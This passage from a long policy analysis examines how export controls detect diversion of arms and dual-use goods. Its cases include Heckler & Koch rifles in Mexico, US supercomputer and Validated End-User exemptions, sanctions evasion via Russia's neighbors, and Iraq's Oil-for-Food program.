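That missile had probably been diverted twice, first into the Syrian war by an unauthorized retransfer and then to the Islamic State by capture, sale or desertion. The export license could not have prevented the second diversion, but it let investigators identify the last lawful owner, which they could not have done if the missile had come from an unrecorded stockpile.

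The investigators could examine only weapons that local forces had recovered and agreed to show them, so the collection is not a random sample of the Islamic State's arsenal. A trace also ends where a manufacturer or government stops answering questions, which makes trade from cooperative countries easier to see. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that such retransfers happened than of how common they were.

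It also shows that a seller can have little leverage over a buyer. Bulgaria could document a broken promise, but the buyer was the United States, its most powerful military ally. Threatening to refuse future sales would have harmed Bulgaria and had little effect on the United States.

### Heckler & Koch's rifles in Mexico

A German case involved a narrower restriction, which applied only to certain parts of the buyer's country. Between 2006 and 2009 the gunmaker Heckler & Koch sold about 9,500 G36 assault rifles to Mexico's defense ministry, which distributed them to police forces. German officials would not approve deliveries to Chiapas, Chihuahua, Guerrero and Jalisco, four states with serious human rights problems, so the end-user certificates named other states. Mexican figures later showed that about half of the rifles had gone to the four excluded states.

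Germany had no program of checks after delivery at the time. The case began in 2010, when Jürgen Grässlin, a German peace campaigner, filed a criminal complaint. It attracted far more attention after September 2014, when police in Iguala, Guerrero, attacked a group of students, 43 of whom disappeared. The Iguala police had G36 rifles.

In February 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two former employees, a sales manager and an office worker, of exporting weapons under licenses obtained with false statements. They received suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months respectively. The court acquitted three other defendants, including two former managing directors, and ordered the company to forfeit about €3.7 million. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the judgment in March 2021.

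The forfeiture was severe compared with the fines in the machine tool cases. It was based on the company's revenue from the illegally exported guns rather than its profit. But nobody went to prison, and the final decision came more than a decade after the last delivery.

The courts also treated the end-user certificates as separate from the licenses, so the case depended on who had known that the certificates were false when the company applied. This probably made it harder to convict people who were less involved in the paperwork. If the licenses had barred the four states, a rifle in Guerrero would have been direct evidence of a breach, much as the press at Nanchang was for the American prosecutors.

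The camouflage effect was unusually strong here because Mexican police commonly carried G36s, so no one could tell from the model that a rifle had been diverted. Only the serial number, or the defense ministry's distribution list, could show whether a rifle was licensed for the state where it was found.

### Looking for illegal sales in share prices

All these methods need a weapon or a document. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara, tries to do without either by looking for signs that investors expect a company to profit from sales that an embargo forbids.

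Suppose a war suddenly gets worse in a country under a UN arms embargo. Fighters there want more weapons, but a company that obeys the embargo cannot sell to them, so the news should not raise its share price. If a company is secretly supplying them, and some investors know or suspect it, its share price may rise. News of peace should lower that company's share price.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara collected events that abruptly raised or lowered the intensity of wars in embargoed countries. They then compared the share prices of arms manufacturers around those dates with what normal market movements would predict. Companies based in countries with high corruption and little openness about arms sales tended to gain when a war intensified, while companies in less corrupt and more open countries did not. One would expect this pattern if breaking an embargo is less risky for companies in the first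 group.

The result is suggestive, but it does not prove that any particular company broke an embargo. A worsening war can also raise legal demand, such as from worried neighbors, although it is less obvious why that would mainly help companies in corrupt countries. Such sudden events are rare, so a few coincidences could affect the estimates. The method misses brokers, old stockpiles and state factories with no traded shares, which supply many wars. It also cannot measure how many weapons reached an embargoed country.

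The method would work less well for licensed trade. If a company may lawfully sell to a country at war, its shares could rise on bad news because investors expect more legal sales.

### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is the main international agreement that deals directly with diversion. Article 11 requires every member involved in a transfer of conventional arms to take measures to prevent their diversion. Before approving a sale, an exporting country must assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce that risk. The measures suggested in the treaty include examining the parties, asking for more documents or assurances, and refusing the export.

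A member that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include warning other affected countries and investigating. The article also requires exporting, importing and transit countries to cooperate and share information, where their own laws allow it.

These duties leave much to each government's judgment. Article 11 sets no level of risk at which a country must refuse a sale, and it does not mention inspections after delivery. A country can therefore comply fully while relying on certificates that it never checks. Article 11 also applies only to complete weapons, and other articles cover ammunition and parts more lightly. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and Russia has not signed.

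### The American firearms rule of 2024

When the US Commerce Department took over licensing of most firearms exports from the State Department in 2020, it dropped State's registration requirement and fees. It also let one license cover several end users, whereas State had required a separate license for each. Commerce's approval rate averaged 94%, compared with 82% under State, though the two agencies' categories of goods did not match exactly.

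Exports to commercial resellers in the 36 high-risk countries rose by 72% between fiscal years 2017–2019 and 2021–2023. State Department officials noticed a similar pattern in the license applications. They found 43 resellers or distributors of expensive firearms in Guatemala, where more than half the population lived in poverty. The officials told GAO that bringing such trends to Commerce's attention had contributed to the later change in policy. They could spot the pattern without an inspection or a recovered gun because they could compare the applications with what they knew about the country.

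In 2023 an assassin killed a presidential candidate in Ecuador with an American gun that Commerce had licensed for export to Peru. Commerce also found that resellers in other countries had diverted firearms to Russia. These cases added to the pressure on Commerce, and in October 2023 it stopped issuing new licenses for firearms exports to nongovernment buyers in most countries while it reviewed its policy.

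At least 11% of the crime guns recovered and traced internationally from 2017 to 2021, or 18,749 guns, had been lawfully exported from the United States, according to *Commerce Department Issues New Rule to Tighten Gun Exports* (2024) by Smoking Gun, a group that campaigns against the gun industry. This figure does not show what share of exported guns ended up in crime, which would be much more useful for deciding on licenses.

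The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Firearms Rule* (2024), which took effect on May 30, 2024, set a presumption of denial for sales to nongovernment buyers in the 36 countries. Commerce also canceled existing licenses for such buyers and cut the normal life of a new firearms license from four years to one. Applicants had to submit an import certificate if the buyer's country required one. For some countries they also had to submit a purchase order, and Commerce generally licensed no more guns than the order covered.

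The rule lasted 16 months. At the end of September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) restored the earlier policy almost completely. BIS cited manufacturers' estimates that the rule would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales. It also argued that rules for firearms should not be stricter than those for more sensitive military goods, and that case-by-case review gave officials enough power to refuse a dangerous sale.

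Some critics had objected that BIS never showed how often legally exported guns sold to private buyers were later traced to crimes. The criticism was fair, because BIS could not calculate that rate from the checks and the crime traces. BIS did not provide the rate when it withdrew the rule either. It defended the reversal mainly by citing cost and consistency, rather than new evidence that diversion was rarer than it had thought.

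Although BIS again allowed more guns to go to the buyers it had considered most likely to divert them, it kept one part of the 2024 rule, a set of new classification numbers that record semiautomatic firearms separately from other guns in export declarations. Some companies had complained that the numbers were redundant because guns already have serial numbers. BIS replied that the numbers help its investigators decide where to look for diversion, and that exporters had already paid the cost of adopting them.

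## Exemptions by performance, customer and destination, 1996 to 2025

When the Commerce Department relaxed its firearms rule in 2025, exporters still had to apply for licenses. Governments often go further and exempt sales from licensing because the product is not powerful enough to worry them, they trust the customer, or they are not trying to restrict the destination country. A government can still keep good records of exempt sales, but dropping the license has often meant losing those records too.

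### Supercomputers and the seller's judgment

In the 1990s, American regulators rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). New rules in 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 consisted of 50 countries that worried officials for military or proliferation reasons, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. A company needed a license to sell a civilian buyer there a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS. The threshold was 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on weapons of mass destruction. For computers between the two thresholds, the seller decided which kind of buyer it had.

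GAO reported in 1998 that the government made this change before identifying how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the computers for military purposes. The Energy Department did not finish its study of the computers' use in nuclear weapons work until June of that year.

Under the 1996 rule, GAO noted, exporters who used the exemption had to record the shipment date, the end use, and the name and address of the end user and every intermediary. Exporters kept these records in their own files.

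In September 1996 the California company Silicon Graphics shipped four computers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to the Arms Control Association. It had no license and had not asked for one. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that at almost the same time the White House refused license requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM, which had orders for similar computers from the same laboratory.

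Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the laboratory would use the computers for environmental research. That use would not have qualified the sale for the exemption, which covered only buyers whose work was entirely civilian. American officials learned of the sale when Russia's minister of atomic energy announced it in January 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* to a congressional subcommittee. Silicon Graphics later admitted the violation and paid $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. The total was almost twice the value of the computers, a much heavier penalty than in the machine tool cases, though the civil penalties also covered other shipments.

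An IBM subsidiary supplied computers to another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. IBM knew that the government might object, because in October 1996 Commerce had refused its February application to sell the laboratory a different model, according to the Arms Control Association (1998). Russia would not return 16 of the computers and said it did not know where another one was. BIS's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) reports that, besides the $8.5 million fine, the subsidiary paid a $171,000 civil penalty and received a two-year export ban, which Commerce suspended.

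Some buyers were harder to classify than a weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics also sold the Chinese Academy of Sciences a computer about twice as powerful as the one it sold to Russia, again without a license. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* objected that the academy helped to develop long-range missiles. But the academy also did a great deal of civilian science, and the 1996 rule let the seller, which had an interest in making the sale, decide which side of the academy's work mattered.

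### Ten days' notice and a visit

Congress responded with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Commerce sent each notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the government's arms control agency. The exporter had to apply for a license only if one of them objected in writing within ten days.

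GAO counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales proceed and objected to 101. The other nine notices were incomplete. Of the 101 applications that followed, Commerce approved 16 and denied six. It returned the other 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales too. Some exporters then switched to computers just under 2,000 MTOPS, which did not need a license.

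The reviewers knew things about buyers that sellers might not. The arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers because of their ties to the military. Nine objections concerned buyers that had previously received computers without a license. Four of those buyers were in India, where the agencies were reacting to new sanctions after its 1998 nuclear tests. For the other five, four in China and one in Israel, the agencies suspected a link to military or weapons work, which had not stopped the earlier sale. Commerce replied that the nine buyers accounted for less than 3% of previous license-free exports. That share is small, but the review delayed the other buyers by only ten days.

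The act also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country, licensed or not. Exporters reported 390 such computers in the first year. Commerce completed checks on 104 and rated them all favorable. Those results excluded a check that was still open, in which officials had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military buyer.

Commerce checked one of the 191 computers that went to China. China refused to let officials see 105 of the others, which exporters had shipped before June 1998, when China first agreed to allow visits. Officials could not visit another 82 because the license exemption had let exporters sell them without the Chinese end-user certificate that China required for a visit.

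If Chinese buyers had diverted ten of the 191 computers, a single random check would have had about a 5% chance of finding one of them. Outside China, Commerce checked 103 of 199 computers. At that rate, random checks would almost certainly have found at least one of ten diverted machines.

Commerce closed the gap in February 1999 by requiring a Chinese certificate for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, including those that needed no license. The exemption continued, but inspectors now had the document China insisted on.

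On completed visits, officers recorded the computer's serial number and location, asked who could use it remotely and looked for security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. These checks could establish that the computer was in the right building, but an officer who watched it run could not know what it had calculated before the visit. GAO warned that officials had only a limited ability to verify how buyers used the machines.

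Computers were also exceeding the thresholds. In July 1999 the government raised the civilian threshold to 12,300 MTOPS and announced that the military one would rise to 6,500, but the duty to check computers still began at 2,000. Commerce complained that checking every computer would soon become impossible as machines got faster and cheaper, but it gave GAO no analysis of when that would happen. The advance notices ended on March 20, 2001, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

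### Trusted customers in China

In June 2007 Commerce began exempting particular customers. Under its Validated End-User program, officials vet a company and its plants once, and suppliers can then ship it agreed types of goods without individual licenses. China was the first country in the program.

An applicant must list the goods it wants and where they will go, and agree to visits by American officials. Officials examine its ownership, its compliance history and how it intends to use the goods, and consult the intelligence agencies about it. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must approve the application unanimously, but can revoke approval by majority vote. The applicant must certify that it will use the goods only for civilian purposes and at the approved plants.

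GAO reported in 2008 that Commerce planned to review each approved company every six months, using public data, intelligence and the company's own reports. Once shipments began, Commerce would also use customs data and suppliers' records. If the information raised doubts, the committee could order an on-site review.

Officials approved the first five companies without visiting them, because they already knew the companies from years of license applications. The Wisconsin Project's *In China We Trust?* (2008) argued that two of the five were not purely civilian. Hua Hong NEC, a chipmaker, belonged mainly to a state conglomerate that also made military electronics. AVIC I, a state manufacturer of fighters and bombers, was one of three owners of BHA, which made aircraft parts. AVIC I also owned half of CATIC, which had bought the Columbus machine tools in 1994.

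The Wisconsin Project warned that, under the rules, an approved company could order more than it needed and pass the surplus to a military affiliate. Suppliers reported their shipments only once a year, so officials might not learn of a diversion until long after the goods were in use. The group did not claim that either company had diverted anything.

A more immediate problem was that in October 2007 China prohibited its companies from hosting foreign officials for export control reviews without permission. The 2004 agreement on visits depended on Chinese end-user certificates, which the new program did not require. In April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to get certificates anyway. GAO found that some suppliers preferred to keep using their existing licenses because the extra paperwork removed much of the benefit of the exemption.

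GAO recommended suspending the program until the two governments agreed on visits. In December, The Washington Times (2008) reported that Commerce had drafted a rule to do so. But the following month China and the United States reached an agreement, which remains classified, and Commerce officials told GAO that on-site reviews had begun. The inspectors' findings are not public. A comparison with licensed trade is also impossible, because Commerce did not let GAO publish how many checks Commerce had made on licensed chipmaking equipment in China.

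The program was small at first. BIS (2009) listed six companies with 20 plants, and suppliers had sent them just over $19 million of goods in about 18 months.

Validated End-User status became far more valuable after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with large memory chip plants there, first received temporary waivers. In 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the waivers with broader Validated End-User status, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

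### The data center version

In October 2024 Commerce extended the program to data centers abroad that wanted AI chips, except in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The new rule requires much more than the original program did (Federal Register, 2024). An applicant must name its current and potential customers, unless the law prevents this, and explain how much computing power each type of use requires. It must also describe who can enter the building or log in to the machines. Its government must give the United States assurances about how the technology will be used.

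An approved data center may transfer the chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. Every six months it must report its current inventory, along with when each item arrived and who received it, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Officials can compare that inventory with suppliers' records and then visit the site to count the chips. They would have less information for these checks if they issued many individual licenses instead.

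The customer list matters because a data center's operator can misuse its chips without moving them, by renting computing power to a barred company. A visitor who only counted the chips would miss this. The rule therefore lets officials set conditions on who may use the computers and how much computing power those users may have, but checking those conditions requires logs as well as a chip count.

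### Did the threat of losing status deter abuse?

Several companies have left the program in China, but none of the published notices accuses them of diverting goods.

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, left in 2016 at its own request. According to the notice reproduced in Visual Compliance (2016), the change was not a response to "activities of concern". In December 2024 Commerce removed three more Chinese companies, including HHGrace, the successor to Hua Hong NEC. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives no reason for removing them, but notes that one had also asked to leave.

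In August 2025 Commerce announced that it would withdraw the status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) says the exemption put American companies at a disadvantage because no American-owned plant had it. Fortune (2025) reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the status of its Nanjing plant soon afterward.

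The absence of expulsions for misconduct could mean that the threat of expulsion deterred cheating. It could equally mean that officials had picked companies unlikely to cheat, or that they missed cheating that took place. Outsiders have no good way to tell which is true, because the results of the on-site reviews are secret.

The threat may have been weak in the early years, because a company that lost its status could still buy the same goods under individual licenses. The Wisconsin Project said that losing the status would hardly be a meaningful penalty. Future access was worth much more to the Korean plants after 2022, because they depended on equipment that Commerce might otherwise refuse to license.

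The 2025 revocations probably weakened the incentive for future holders of this status to behave well, because the stated reasons were unrelated to the companies' conduct. Commerce eased the change by giving the companies 120 days to apply for licenses and promising to approve what their existing plants needed, but not expansion or better technology. Samsung and SK Hynix then received annual licenses for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

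The change brought back review before shipment with a moderate increase in licensing work. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS expected about 1,000 more applications a year, roughly 3% of the number it processed in 2025.

SMIC's later history also shows that vetting goes out of date. Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, four years after the company left the program, citing evidence of dealings with the Chinese military industry. Exporters need a license to send listed companies controlled goods, and often much else. Kharon, a risk research company, reports that the American equipment maker Applied Materials later agreed to pay $252 million over unlicensed shipments to SMIC through South Korea. Officials had once judged SMIC safe enough to buy without licenses, though this doesn't show that it misused anything it received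 as a trusted customer.

### Goods rerouted to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned or restricted a wide range of exports to Russia. Many of the same goods, including ordinary microchips, could still be exported to Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan without a license. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods cross the borders between them with few checks. An American export declaration might name the first buyer in Kyrgyzstan, but nobody had to report where the chips went next.

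Researchers therefore turned to mirror trade data, the separate records that two countries keep of the same trade. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made the method well known with *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), a study of Chinese tariffs. Exporters in Hong Kong had little reason to misreport what they sent to China, whereas Chinese importers could save money by declaring less. For each product, Fisman and Wei measured

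evasion gap = log(exports that Hong Kong recorded) − log(imports that China recorded).

They found that the gap rose by about 3% for each percentage point increase in the tax rate. The gap was smaller when similar products had high taxes, which suggests that importers declared heavily taxed goods as similar ones with lower taxes.

The method is persuasive because it compares gaps across products. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not, so the two records would differ even if everyone reported honestly. But if freight adds 5% to every product, it shifts all the gaps equally and cannot explain why the gap grows with the tax.

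Fisman and Wei later applied the method to antiques in *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009). Many countries restrict antique exports, so sellers there have more reason to hide shipments than American importers do. The United States recorded more antiques arriving than the exporting countries recorded leaving, and the difference was greater for more corrupt countries. Toys from the same countries showed no such pattern.

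With Russia, the missing record is more likely to be at the declared destination. If Germany records $10 million of chips leaving for Kyrgyzstan and Kyrgyzstan records only $4 million arriving, the other $6 million may have gone straight to Russia under papers that named a Kyrgyz buyer. The Financial Times made this comparison in 2023 for about $2 billion of controlled EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and found that only about half appeared to have arrived.

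But if the chips do pass through Kyrgyz customs before a trader sends them to Russia, the two records match. The sign of diversion is then an unusual rise in trade. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov looked for this in *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), a working paper from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. They found that exports from the EU, Britain and the United States to Russia's neighbors in the Caucasus and Central Asia rose after the invasion, and rose more for sanctioned goods than for others. The extra trade was small compared with the direct exports Russia had lost.

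That limits the route's economic importance more than its military importance. Microchips are cheap and a missile needs few of them, so a trade that is tiny in national statistics could supply many weapons.

Both kinds of evidence have innocent explanations. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and customs officers in two countries may classify the same item differently. A shipment through a trading hub can appear under the hub in one country's records and under the country of origin in another's. Countries that assemble and re-export equipment, as Malaysia does with AI servers, can show large discrepancies without any crime.

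Legitimate demand in Russia's neighbors also grew. Many Russians moved there in 2022, some with their businesses. A shop in Kazakhstan that used to buy German goods from a distributor in Moscow might now order them from Germany, so recorded exports to Kazakhstan would rise even though the goods had always ended up there. Comparing sanctioned goods with other goods removes causes that affect both equally, but it doesn't remove a surge in legitimate demand for the sanctioned ones.

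Recovered weapons provide a separate test. In January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts published an analysis of almost 2,800 foreign parts found in Russian weapons. About 95% came from companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions, and 72% from American companies. In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had launched in a single night contained more than 100,000 foreign-made parts. His figure includes Chinese parts and must rest on parts lists for each type of weapon, since nobody could have dismantled them all.

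These counts leave little doubt that Russia kept getting Western technology, but they are weaker evidence of which exemption failed. An American company's chip may have come from a factory in Asia, and Russia may have bought it before the war. Small chips usually have a date or batch code instead of a unique serial number, so even a cooperative manufacturer may be unable to name the first buyer.

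### What each exemption left on file

| Exemption | Before shipment | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Computers below the threshold, 1996–1997 | Notes in the exporter's files | No routine check |
| The same, after the 1998 act | Notice to officials, who could object | A required visit, rarely possible in China |
| Validated End-User plants in China | Vetting of the company and site | Periodic reports and possible visits |
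| Validated End-User data centers | Vetting, customer list and government assurances | Inventory every six months and possible visits |
| License-free goods sent to Russia's neighbors | At most a customs declaration naming the first buyer | No duty to report resale |

In principle, the customer exemptions produced the most useful records. An approved company stays in one place, wants to buy again and has agreed to let inspectors in, so an official can ask it to account for what it received. The records required by the data center rule are the closest to the inventories that nuclear inspectors use, although the operator supplies the figures and the rule does not guarantee an inspection.

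The performance exemption at first relied on records that did little to prevent or reveal an illegal sale. Congress improved it considerably by requiring notice, and Commerce did so again by requiring a Chinese certificate, both without requiring a license for every sale. The two episodes in China also show that dropping a license requirement can accidentally remove a document that another part of the system needs.

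The destination exemption preserved the least oversight because it lets a government stop asking about individual buyers. Commerce could visit the first buyer in Kyrgyzstan, but a trader who had already resold the chips had no inventory to show and was often not bound by any license conditions. Investigators had to work backward from trade statistics and wreckage after the chips had reached Russia.

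## Approved import routes for Iraq and Iran, 1996 to 2025

Almost any seller could lawfully ship microchips to Kyrgyzstan, so a delivery there did not show that anyone had broken a rule. By contrast, the UN Security Council opened one approved import route for Iraq in 1996 and one for Iran's nuclear purchases in 2016. If a purchase covered by the rules took another route, it was a breach, whatever the buyer meant to do with the goods.

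The Iraqi case is unusually well documented because, after the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators could read the fallen government's contracts and bank records and compare them with what UN supervisors had seen. Investigators have not had similar access to the Iranian government's records.

### How Oil-for-Food worked

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned most trade with it. From December 1996 the Oil-for-Food program let Iraq sell oil again and spend part of the proceeds on food, medicine and a growing range of other civilian goods. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later led the Independent Inquiry Committee, which investigated the program. The committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) reports that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods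 from 3,614 companies.

Iraq was not supposed to have access to its oil revenue. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account at a French bank in New York, and the bank paid Iraq's suppliers from that account. Between 25% and 30% of the revenue went to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

A company that wanted to sell Iraq water pumps first signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry, and its own government forwarded the contract to the UN. Customs experts there checked the price and confirmed that pumps were on a purchasing plan the secretary-general had approved. The contract then went to the sanctions committee, where any of the Security Council's 15 members could block it. If nobody objected, the company shipped the pumps to one of four border points, and the bank paid only after UN-hired inspectors had certified their entry. A seller whose cargo went elsewhere would not have been paid, a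 safeguard that Norway lacked when it licensed the export of heavy water to Frankfurt.

The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) identifies a basic flaw in this design. Iraq chose its own customers and, outside the Kurdish north, its own suppliers, so companies that wanted the business had a reason to do what Iraq asked.

For the first three years, the sanctions committee reviewed every contract for goods. UN staff later approved more and more of the harmless ones, while the committee continued to review those with a possible military use. From 2002, weapons inspectors screened applications against a Goods Review List, and only contracts that included a listed item went to the committee.

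### Monitoring dual-use imports

A separate system, also begun in 1996, tracked dual-use goods after they arrived in Iraq. The exporting government and Iraq each had to notify UN inspectors before a listed item was shipped. Inspectors could then check the item at the border, visit the warehouse and the user, and compare both notices with the declarations Iraq made twice a year.

Iraq's approved import route worked well for the goods it covered. UNMOVIC was the last UN commission to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. Its 2007 review, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use declared imports in banned weapons programs between 1996 and December 1998, when the inspectors left.

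In the same years, however, inspectors came across listed equipment for which nobody had filed a notice. Iraqi officials said the factories had bought it on the "local market", meaning from private traders. Because every listed import required a notice, inspectors could recognize these purchases as breaches without proving what the equipment was for, but they had to be inside the factory to see the equipment.

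From 1999 to late 2002 there were no inspectors in Iraq. Exporting governments kept sending notices, but Iraq stopped. During this period an Iraqi state company imported at least 380 missile engines through an Iraqi trader and a foreign one. Iraq used some of its purchases from this period in the Al Samoud 2, a missile that UNMOVIC ruled illegal in February 2003. Exporters would not have notified the UN of such sales. Iraq also bought chemical and biological equipment outside the notification system. It later declared most of this equipment, and UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had used it for weapons.

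### Kickbacks inside the program, trade outside it

The Oil-for-Food scandal was more about money than goods. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated how much Iraq earned illicitly while the program ran, from 1997 to 2003.

| Source of illicit income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inside the program: kickbacks on imports | $1,583 million |
| Inside the program: surcharges on oil | $229 million |
| Outside the program: trade with Jordan | $3,377 million |
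| Outside the program: trade with Syria | $3,132 million |
| Outside the program: trade with Turkey | $807 million |
| Outside the program: trade with Egypt | $45 million |
| Outside the program: other border trade | $1,030 million |

About 82% of the $10.2 billion therefore came from outside the approved route. A summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, gives a higher figure for smuggled oil, $10.99 billion, but this includes $2.6 billion that Iraq earned before the program began.

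The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, similarly estimated that Iraq earned $10.9 billion illicitly from 1990 to 2003, including $1.7 billion from abuse of the Oil-for-Food program. Volcker's total for roughly the same period is $12.8 billion, mostly because its estimate for Jordan is higher.

In a typical kickback, Iraq demanded a 10% "after-sales-service fee". A supplier selling $1 million worth of pumps would write $1.1 million in the contract, collect that amount from the UN account and send $100,000 to an account that Iraq controlled. An inspector who counted the pumps at the border would have found nothing wrong. Only the price could have revealed the kickback, and many of the goods had no standard market price. The Independent Inquiry Committee found kickbacks on the contracts of 2,253 suppliers, or 62% of all suppliers, though an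 agent may sometimes have paid without the supplier's knowledge.

In 2001 and 2002, when Iraq was demanding kickbacks on every contract, UN staff sent the sanctions committee at least 70 reports that questioned prices. The committee appears to have held up only one of the contracts in those reports over its price.

The oil surcharges show that supervisors could limit abuse once they acted on what they knew. From late 2000, Iraq made buyers pay an illicit surcharge of up to 50 cents a barrel on top of the official price, which they could afford only if that price was below the market price. In October 2001, Britain and the United States began to withhold approval of the price until after the oil had been loaded, when its market value was known. This left buyers less margin to pay the surcharge. Iraq dropped it in September 2002, although by then fewer companies were buying Iraqi oil and the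 humanitarian account had lost income.

### A pipeline in plain sight

Much of the trade outside the program was openly known. The sanctions committee "took note" of Jordan's oil imports in 1991 and did not try to monitor them. Turkey and Syria each signed a trade agreement with Iraq in 2000. A disused pipeline to Syria reopened that November, and the press reported it widely. The committee needed unanimous consent to act, and it could not agree even to send Syria a letter asking about the pipeline. Syria joined the Security Council in 2002, which gave it a veto over any inquiry by the committee.

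The border inspectors' orders covered only cargo that belonged to the program, so thousands of trucks and ships carried other goods in and out of Iraq without UN inspection.

The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated the amount of smuggled oil with a calculation much like the one nuclear inspectors use for plutonium. From 1997 to 2003, in millions of barrels:

5,201 produced − 832 used in Iraq − 296 pumped back into the ground − 3,431 sold through the program = 642.

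About 16% of the oil available for export was unaccounted for, but this figure does not show who bought it or what Iraq bought with the money.

Income is also a poor measure of purchases, since Iraq left some of the money in foreign banks. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Finance and Procurement* estimates that Iraq spent almost $4 billion on goods from or through Jordan between 1991 and 2003. It also found contracts worth $1.18 billion under the agreement with Syria and $303.5 million under the one with Turkey. Suppliers had probably not completed some of these contracts when the war began. These sums cover all goods, and nobody has established how much was military.

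Civilian paperwork hid some of Iraq's military purchases. In captured lists of Syrian and Turkish contracts, wherever the Trade Ministry appeared as the buyer, notes beside the entries identified the real customer as the Defense Ministry or the commission that ran Iraq's arms factories. The Syrian company SES International signed $11.3 million of contracts with the Trade Ministry, and more than 80% of the goods by value were for two arms manufacturers. The former trade minister denied this and said that his ministry had bought only civilian goods from SES, including timber under Oil-for-Food. If the captured records are right, SES was supplying Iraq's military while also trading lawfully under Oil-for-Food, which would have made its illicit shipments look more ordinary.

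Some diversion also went through the program itself. Senior officials told civilian ministries to order goods for the military and the intelligence services, which could not buy for themselves. The Agriculture Ministry did this most often, and the goods were usually vehicles, especially trucks. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the trade minister also described buying generators, office computers and building materials for the Defense Ministry and the arms commission. Such goods are useful to an army but matter much less than missile engines.

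UN supervisors had seen the suspicious prices and knew about the pipeline, but these audits suggest they ignored both. They knew much less about who the real buyers were behind the contracts with Iraq's neighbors, or what the trucks were carrying.

Even afterward, lawful purchases could be hard to tell from illicit ones. The Iraq Survey Group listed purchases that appeared to be dual-use but could not determine whether they had broken sanctions, because it lacked full technical details and did not know whether the UN had approved them. Investigators need the list of approvals to apply a rule that makes every unapproved purchase illegal.

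### Iran's procurement channel

In 2015, Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal. From January 2016, the Council had to approve in advance any sale to Iran of items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list or the group's dual-use list, which includes advanced machine tools. It also had to approve related services, including training and repairs.

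The requirement applied to civilian industry as well as nuclear plants, so an Iranian car factory that wanted a listed machine tool had to use the same channel as a uranium plant.

*Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, explains the application steps. Only governments could apply, so a German exporter had to go to the German authorities first. The application had to describe the item, name the exporter, importer and user, and give the address where the item would be used, which could differ from the user's head office. Iran's atomic energy organization signed the end-use certificate for nuclear purchases, and the country's industry ministry signed it for all others.

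The Security Council passed each application to a working group of the deal's parties, including Iran. The group had 20 working days, extendable to 30, to make a recommendation, and it could recommend approval only by consensus. If it recommended refusal, two members could ask for a review by the Joint Commission, the body that supervised the deal. In either case, the Security Council then had five working days to decide. An ordinary approval could therefore take 25 working days, and a disputed one about 50, not counting the time needed for translation or the exporter's national license.

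Some thought the review was too slow, because exporters had to wait longer than they would for a sale to most countries. David Albright and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that wanted tighter rules for Iran, argued instead that officials had too little time to investigate buyers. Their *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (2016, updated in 2017) reports that individual agencies typically had one to five days for each application.

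The exporting government had to obtain the right to verify where and how the buyer used the item, and be able to exercise it, but it did not have to carry out a check. By mid-2017 there were no reports that any government had carried one out.

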